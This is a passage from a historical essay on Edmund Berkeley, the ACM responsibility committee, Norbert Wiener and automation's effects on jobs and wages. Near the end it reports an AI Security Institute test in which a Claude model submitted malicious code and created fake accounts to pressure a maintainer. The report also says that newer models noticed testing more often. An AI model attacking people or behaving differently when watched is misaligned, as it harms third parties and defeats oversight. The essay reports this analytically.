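### The ACM committee

In June 1958 Berkeley wrote to the secretary of the Association for Computing Machinery to ask for a committee on the subject. According to Longo, he asked whether computer scientists had a special responsibility like that of the atomic scientists. He also wanted the committee to recommend socially desirable uses of computers, such as helping to reduce unemployment during that year's recession. He was thus still concerned with both dangers he had named in *Giant Brains*.

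The committee's members were Saul Gorn of the University of Pennsylvania (the chairman), Arvid Jacobson of Wayne State University, Melvin Shader of IBM, and Berkeley. They soon disagreed about patriotism. Gorn pointed out that many ACM members did government work, and he thought the association had a purely scientific function. Berkeley, who in *Giant Brains* had described loyalty that stops at the nation as a kind of arrested growth, replied that the ACM was an international society. He put loyalty to one's country and loyalty to the United Nations on the agenda. Jacobson answered that people could speak of loyalty to the UN only after they had accepted their loyalties to community and country, and he wanted to keep the subject out of any resolution.

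The finished report, printed in 1959 in Berkeley's magazine, then called Computers and Automation, left the dispute unsettled. It listed a computer person's duties to profession, employer, country and mankind without ranking them. It found that he cannot rightly ignore these responsibilities, delegate them, neglect to think about how his work may benefit or harm society, or avoid choosing when his duties conflict. It also held that someone who considers an employer's order immoral must argue, resign or do both. The committee's examples of desirable uses included cancer research, traffic problems and translation. Unemployment, which Berkeley had raised in his letter, does not appear in the report.

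The committee's example of an obviously undesirable use came from W. H. Pickering, head of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He warned that a radar set, a telephone circuit and a computer would decide to destroy an enemy nation, too quickly for anyone to check the calculations. An engineer could agree with this warning about machines that decide to launch and still design guidance for missiles that only people could launch. The example is therefore a less clear judgment against missile guidance systems than Longo takes it to be.

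Chapter 12 of *Giant Brains* did not explain how a catastrophe could begin without an antisocial person at the controls. Berkeley gave an example in his 1962 book. In October 1960, the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, mistook the moon for a flight of missiles. Air Marshal Roy Slemon, who was in command at the air defense headquarters in Colorado, doubted the report and telephoned Thule to check.

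The ACM's Council received the committee's report on December 4, 1958, but put it aside because members had not had a chance to read it. On March 4, 1959, the Council accepted the report, defeated a motion to discharge the committee, and kept the committee on stand-by (Computers and Automation, 1959). Council member Maurice Wilkes, a British computer pioneer, had warned that some foreign authorities might treat the ACM's publications differently, for example in the mail, if they included such material.

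This was a modest success for voluntary responsibility. The ACM had agreed that the subject was proper for its members, and it held discussions. At its 1962 conference, a panel that included both Berkeley and Jacobson discussed computers in advanced defense systems (Brown, Abt and colleagues, 1962, *Social aspects and responsibilities*). But the report did not commit the association to anything. The committee could not stop a project, and the report offered no help to a member who lost a job by following its advice.

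### The 1972 speech

In August 1972 the ACM honored Berkeley as its founder at its 25th anniversary dinner in Boston. Some members had asked the organizers to keep him off the program. He spoke for less than seven minutes. According to Longo, he said that anyone working to further the military use of computers should resign, and that he was ashamed of his field because of its part in the Vietnam War. He called it a "gross neglect of responsibility" that the association had no committees investigating whether uses of computers were good or evil.

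When Berkeley criticized Honeywell by name for its antipersonnel bombs, several prominent members walked out, led by Grace Hopper, who had worked with him in Aiken's laboratory during the war. The IEEE Computer Society says that those who left worked for companies and military agencies he had singled out, and that the ACM never publicly mentioned the speech.

The committee of 1958 had told computer people to question their employers' orders. Berkeley was now asking them to give up particular jobs, and the people with those jobs had the most to lose by agreeing. They may also have believed that they were doing right by their country, as Jacobson had argued, and in that case an appeal to conscience would give them no reason to leave.

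Berkeley seems to have recognized the problem. In a 1976 editorial in Computers and People, he wrote that nobody expected a computer professional to have any special responsibility toward society. He wished these professionals would become "information engineers", with a duty to the public like a civil engineer's. States license civil engineers, and one whose bridge collapses can lose the license or face a lawsuit, so their duty rests on more than conscience. Berkeley's comparison therefore implies the kind of public regulation he had proposed in 1949.

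## How other postwar writers saw the same machines

Berkeley looked to public bodies to control thinking machines, while Norbert Wiener turned to the unions. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In August 1949, he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. A large corporation had asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic control mechanisms, and he had refused to advise it.

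### Wiener's warning about jobs

Wiener (1949), in *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, wrote that he would have told the company to build a small, cheap, fast computer, feed it readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers, and let it turn the shafts that work the plant. Sensors on the shafts would send their positions back to the computer so it could correct its own actions. The same machine could do another job with a new tape of instructions, so manufacturers could mass-produce it. Wiener thought this would undoubtedly lead to "the factory without employees". He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war forced industry to replace the workers it lost to the armed services.

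Wiener (1948) had already compared automatic machinery to slave labor in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from his book *Cybernetics*. He argued that anyone who competes with slaves must accept a slave's conditions, and that no American laborer with a pick and shovel could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The new machines, he wrote, would likewise devalue the brain's routine decisions, until the average person had nothing to sell that was worth buying.

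Wiener's claim is about wages as well as jobs, whereas Berkeley wrote only about jobs. The steam shovel lowers the value of digging, but a laborer can learn to do something else, so Wiener's conclusion follows only if the machines take over nearly everything an ordinary person can learn to do. He said explicitly that he was imagining the revolution as already complete.

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, was more specific about which jobs would disappear. He expected the machines to replace office workers as readily as factory hands, but not to reach the corner grocery or garage, where the business was too small or the work too varied. He predicted that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He was less gloomy in the revised edition because he had since met managers who took their social obligations seriously.

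### Whether a machine can do what nobody intended

Berkeley feared that antisocial people would control the machines, and Wiener similarly argued in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that the danger came from how people used them. But Wiener also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He warned that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will follow its instructions just as literally, while one that can learn will not necessarily make the decisions its owners would have made.

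British computer builders were debating a related question. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) describes how three speakers responded to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace's remark that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to perform. Douglas Hartree agreed, saying the machine carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Max Newman had doubts, because even a moderately long program can be too complex for its writer to predict. Alan Turing accepted that a working machine does what we order, but saw no reason to suppose that we know what the orders will lead to.

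Turing also asked what would happen if machines came to think better than people. In his broadcast, he said that people might keep them subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but would still feel greatly humbled. In another talk that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he supposed that machines could learn from experience and sharpen their wits by talking to each other. In that case, he said, they would soon outstrip us, and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

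Turing's point about orders is much better supported than his forecast. A program that surprises its writer may still have no means of taking control, and Turing neither explained how a machine would gain control nor proposed a remedy.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described how people could lose control of a machine no cleverer than they are. His example was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy by studying past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the man who wrote it. A machine may also act so fast that nobody understands what it is doing in time to stop it. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles, and a machine trained on war games could win on points while destroying the country it was defending. Wiener concluded that people must check, before starting such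 a machine, that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire".

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation of Wiener in *Science* the same year. He argued that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Wiener could have accepted all of this, because the bottle factory's owner sets the output target and the disaster comes from a subsidiary step the owner did not foresee. Hartree meant to reassure his listeners when he said that computers obey literally, but Wiener thought literal obedience made a badly stated purpose dangerous.

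### The builders and the managers

Howard Aiken, who ran the Harvard laboratory where Berkeley had served, dismissed talk of thinking machines. In The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950), he said that computers "can't think any more than a stone" and that nothing would ever substitute for the mathematician. Thomas J. Watson, IBM's president, said in the same article that a computer only leaves the scientist more time for creative thinking.

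One job for the Air Force shows what they had in mind. Aiken's assistant Peter Young had to work out how fast a new bomber should fly to save fuel. Before the machine could start, he spent two days preparing the problem and punching it onto tape. The machine then produced 7,920 results in 36 hours, which would have taken Young a month of work around the clock by hand.

In another example from the article, two mathematicians at the Naval Observatory had spent every working day calculating the moon's positions for the current year, while IBM's machine computed more than eight positions an hour. Even if Watson was right that no machine replaces a scientist, people who calculated for a living could still lose their work.

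Advocates of the automatic factory said openly that it would need few workers. In November 1946 *Fortune* asked its readers to imagine a plant as clean as a hydroelectric station, with nobody on the production floor. Berkeley listed the issue among his references and used the same comparison. In the same issue, Eric Leaver and J. J. Brown's article *Machines Without Men* pointed out that such machines would work around the clock and never ask for higher wages.

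John Diebold, a young management consultant, made a more cautious case in *Automation* (1952), the book that did most to popularize the word. He argued that firms would gain little by attaching controls to existing machines. They would instead have to redesign their products and processes, which would take time and skilled management, and the new plants would still need people to design and maintain them. He did not expect mass unemployment. Employers' organizations were even more optimistic. The National Association of Manufacturers' *Calling All Jobs* (1954) promised better machines and more jobs by 1975, based on "the history of industry".

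Wiener and the managers disagreed largely about speed. If 5 percent of a firm's workers retire or leave each year and are not replaced, the firm can halve its workforce in about 14 years without dismissing anyone. Wiener's ten to twenty years might therefore be manageable if young people who would once have taken those jobs could find others, but his two-year wartime scenario would not be. He stressed that scenario when he spoke to the Society for the Advancement of Management, where many businessmen agreed with him that the revolution had begun, according to Time's *Come the Revolution*.

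### Was Berkeley unoriginal?

In his 1950 review, Frankel called the two social chapters of *Giant Brains* "platitudinous" and Berkeley's outlook "amiable but entirely unoriginal". He credited Wiener with predicting the industrial revolution that Berkeley discusses in them. Berkeley's and Wiener's books do overlap a good deal.

| Subject | Wiener, *Cybernetics* (1948) | Berkeley, chapter 12 (1949) |
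|---|---|---|
| The machine | A computer can run an automatic factory | A thinking machine joined to an acting one can run a factory |
| Workers | Routine mental skills lose their market value | Skills that took years to learn become worthless |
| Suppressing the knowledge | Hopeless, since worse engineers would take over | Probably impossible |
| Misuse | Power gathers in unscrupulous hands | Antisocial people may get at the controls |
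| Obstacles | Market values; unions unprepared for the question | Ignorance, prejudice and narrow loyalties |
| Remedy | A society not based on buying and selling; an informed public | Regulation, international inspection, a profit-sharing rule, a public commission |

Berkeley knew of *Cybernetics*, but his bibliography lists it under "The Human Brain" and not under "The Robot Machine", where the *Fortune* articles appear. His index gives no other page for Wiener's name. He could have taken the idea of the automatic factory from *Fortune*, which described it two years before Wiener's book. The overlap shows that the diagnosis was not new in 1949, but not that Berkeley borrowed from Wiener.

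Frankel's verdict is fair to Berkeley's diagnosis but too harsh on his remedies. Wiener's *Cybernetics* has no rule for dividing profits and no plan for inspection. The atomic-energy plans of 1946 had already proposed an international agency, but Berkeley's proposal that inspectors examine the problems people run on computers goes beyond anything in Wiener. Frankel's review does not mention this proposal, although he was one of the physicists who had run the hydrogen-bomb calculations on ENIAC, the kind of work Berkeley wanted inspected.

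### Does the danger start with the user or the machine?

Berkeley's answer was the user. Turing and the later Wiener thought that a machine could cause harm that no user wanted.

Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. The operators were trying to treat the patients, and a software defect was at fault. Keeping antisocial people away from the controls therefore does not make a machine safe. The accidents are not, however, an example of a machine finding its own way to a goal.

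An incident in July 2026 is closer to what Wiener described. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that during one of its tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No user had asked for this, and the institute says that no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When they asked the model separately, its answer was often that attacking would be harmful.

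That last result does not quite fit "The Monkey's Paw". Wiener's literal-minded machine does damage because nobody has told it what matters, but this model could often identify the harm and attacked anyway. The testers also contributed by leaving internet access on and switching the cybersecurity safeguards off. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse outside a test.

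Plenty of recent evidence also supports Berkeley's view. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. The centre said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

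Both dangers are therefore real, and malicious users are the more common problem in these two reports. To find out which danger matters more overall, investigators would need to check whether each serious incident would still have happened with a well-meaning user. They could replay it with different instructions, as the institute did, and then compare the total damage from each kind, which neither report gives.

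### Does automation reduce jobs or labor's share of income?

Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment failed. The war he feared began in Korea in June 1950, but unemployment in the United States averaged 3 percent in 1952, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Between 1959 and 1969, the period his letter pointed to, the annual average never exceeded 6.7 percent, compared with about 25 percent at the worst of the Depression. His first mistake was about how quickly the machines would arrive. Few factories had a computer in 1952, so these figures do not refute his economics.

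The manufacturers' forecast was more accurate. The number of Americans with jobs rose from 60 million in 1954 to about 86 million in 1975, although a recession raised unemployment to 8.5 percent that year. By 2025, more than 160 million Americans had jobs, and unemployment was 4.4 percent in December. About 80 percent of people aged 25 to 54 were employed in 2025, compared with less than two-thirds in 1949, mainly because many more women were in paid work.

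Some groups of workers fared much worse. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, an online forum post that tests his prediction, includes an estimate that more than a million factory workers lost their jobs in a first wave of automation, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. The post dates the decline in industrial workers from the 1960s, but employment in manufacturing as a whole didn't peak until 1979.

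Wiener's argument about wages has held up better than his argument about jobs. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) estimated that automation of routine tasks accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure over four decades. Most of the workers who lost ground still had jobs, but their skills earned them less.

Employees' share of national income has also fallen, though only after a long rise. Pay and benefits were about 52 percent of gross domestic income in 1949 and 58 percent in 1970. By the third quarter of 2026 they had fallen to 49.6 percent. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reported that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

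Automation may be only part of the reason labor's share of income fell. Foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing profits of a few large companies could also have lowered it, and some of its earlier rise came from farmers and shopkeepers becoming employees. Pay can also rise while labor's share falls. If a country's income doubles while labor's share drops from 58 to 50 percent, total pay still rises by about 72 percent, so Berkeley's businessman would still have customers.

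Economists could settle more of this by following workers for years in firms that automate early and in similar firms that automate late. If displaced workers found other jobs at lower pay, that would support Wiener's wage argument. A lasting fall in the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs while the economy is growing would be evidence for his larger fear.

### Who should have control?

Berkeley proposed public regulation and a commission. Wiener offered to support Reuther's union in either of two policies. It could help produce the machines and secure the profits for labor, or it could try to suppress the idea completely. Reuther replied that he was interested, but the union did neither. He worked instead for a program that would, as *The CIO Faces Automation* quotes him, help to assure "a stabilized reservoir of purchasing power" during the transition. His program answered Berkeley's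 businessman as well as Wiener.

Unions have won real control in some workplaces. In 1960, West Coast dockworkers agreed to let employers bring in machinery in return for $29 million, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. East and Gulf Coast dockworkers ratified a contract in 2025 that keeps fully automated equipment out of their ports. But dockworkers can close a port, and few other workers have that kind of power. About one American worker in ten belongs to a union, compared with about a third in the mid-1950s.

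Wiener also tried to have professionals control the machines, as Berkeley later did through the ACM. In a 1947 open letter, he answered a request for information about controlled missiles by questioning the custom of sharing research freely. The same year he refused to speak at Aiken's computer symposium because the machines were being used for war, but the symposium went ahead without him. Wiener told Reuther that his own refusal to advise the corporation would achieve little by itself, since other people would soon have the same ideas.

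Managers have kept most of the control, and a recent American arrangement adds outside checks but leaves that control with them. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

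This is weaker than the regulation of banks and railroads Berkeley took as his model, because the companies choose the auditors and could withdraw from the agreement. The companies must also hire the auditors a month before the standards are due. Financial auditing gives some reason for caution. American companies had been hiring outside auditors for decades when Enron collapsed in 2001, and the next year Congress set up a public board to inspect the auditors. On the other hand, an auditor inside a company may find problems that a government inspector would miss, and six companies can agree to hire auditors faster than Congress can pass a law.

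The arrangement will be tested when an auditor finds a serious fault in a product that a company is about to release, since signed contracts with auditors will not show whether it works. If the company delays the release even though the delay hurts its business, voluntary control will have done what Berkeley wanted a public body to do. If the company releases the product anyway and faces no consequences, the case for giving a public body the power to stop it will be much stronger.
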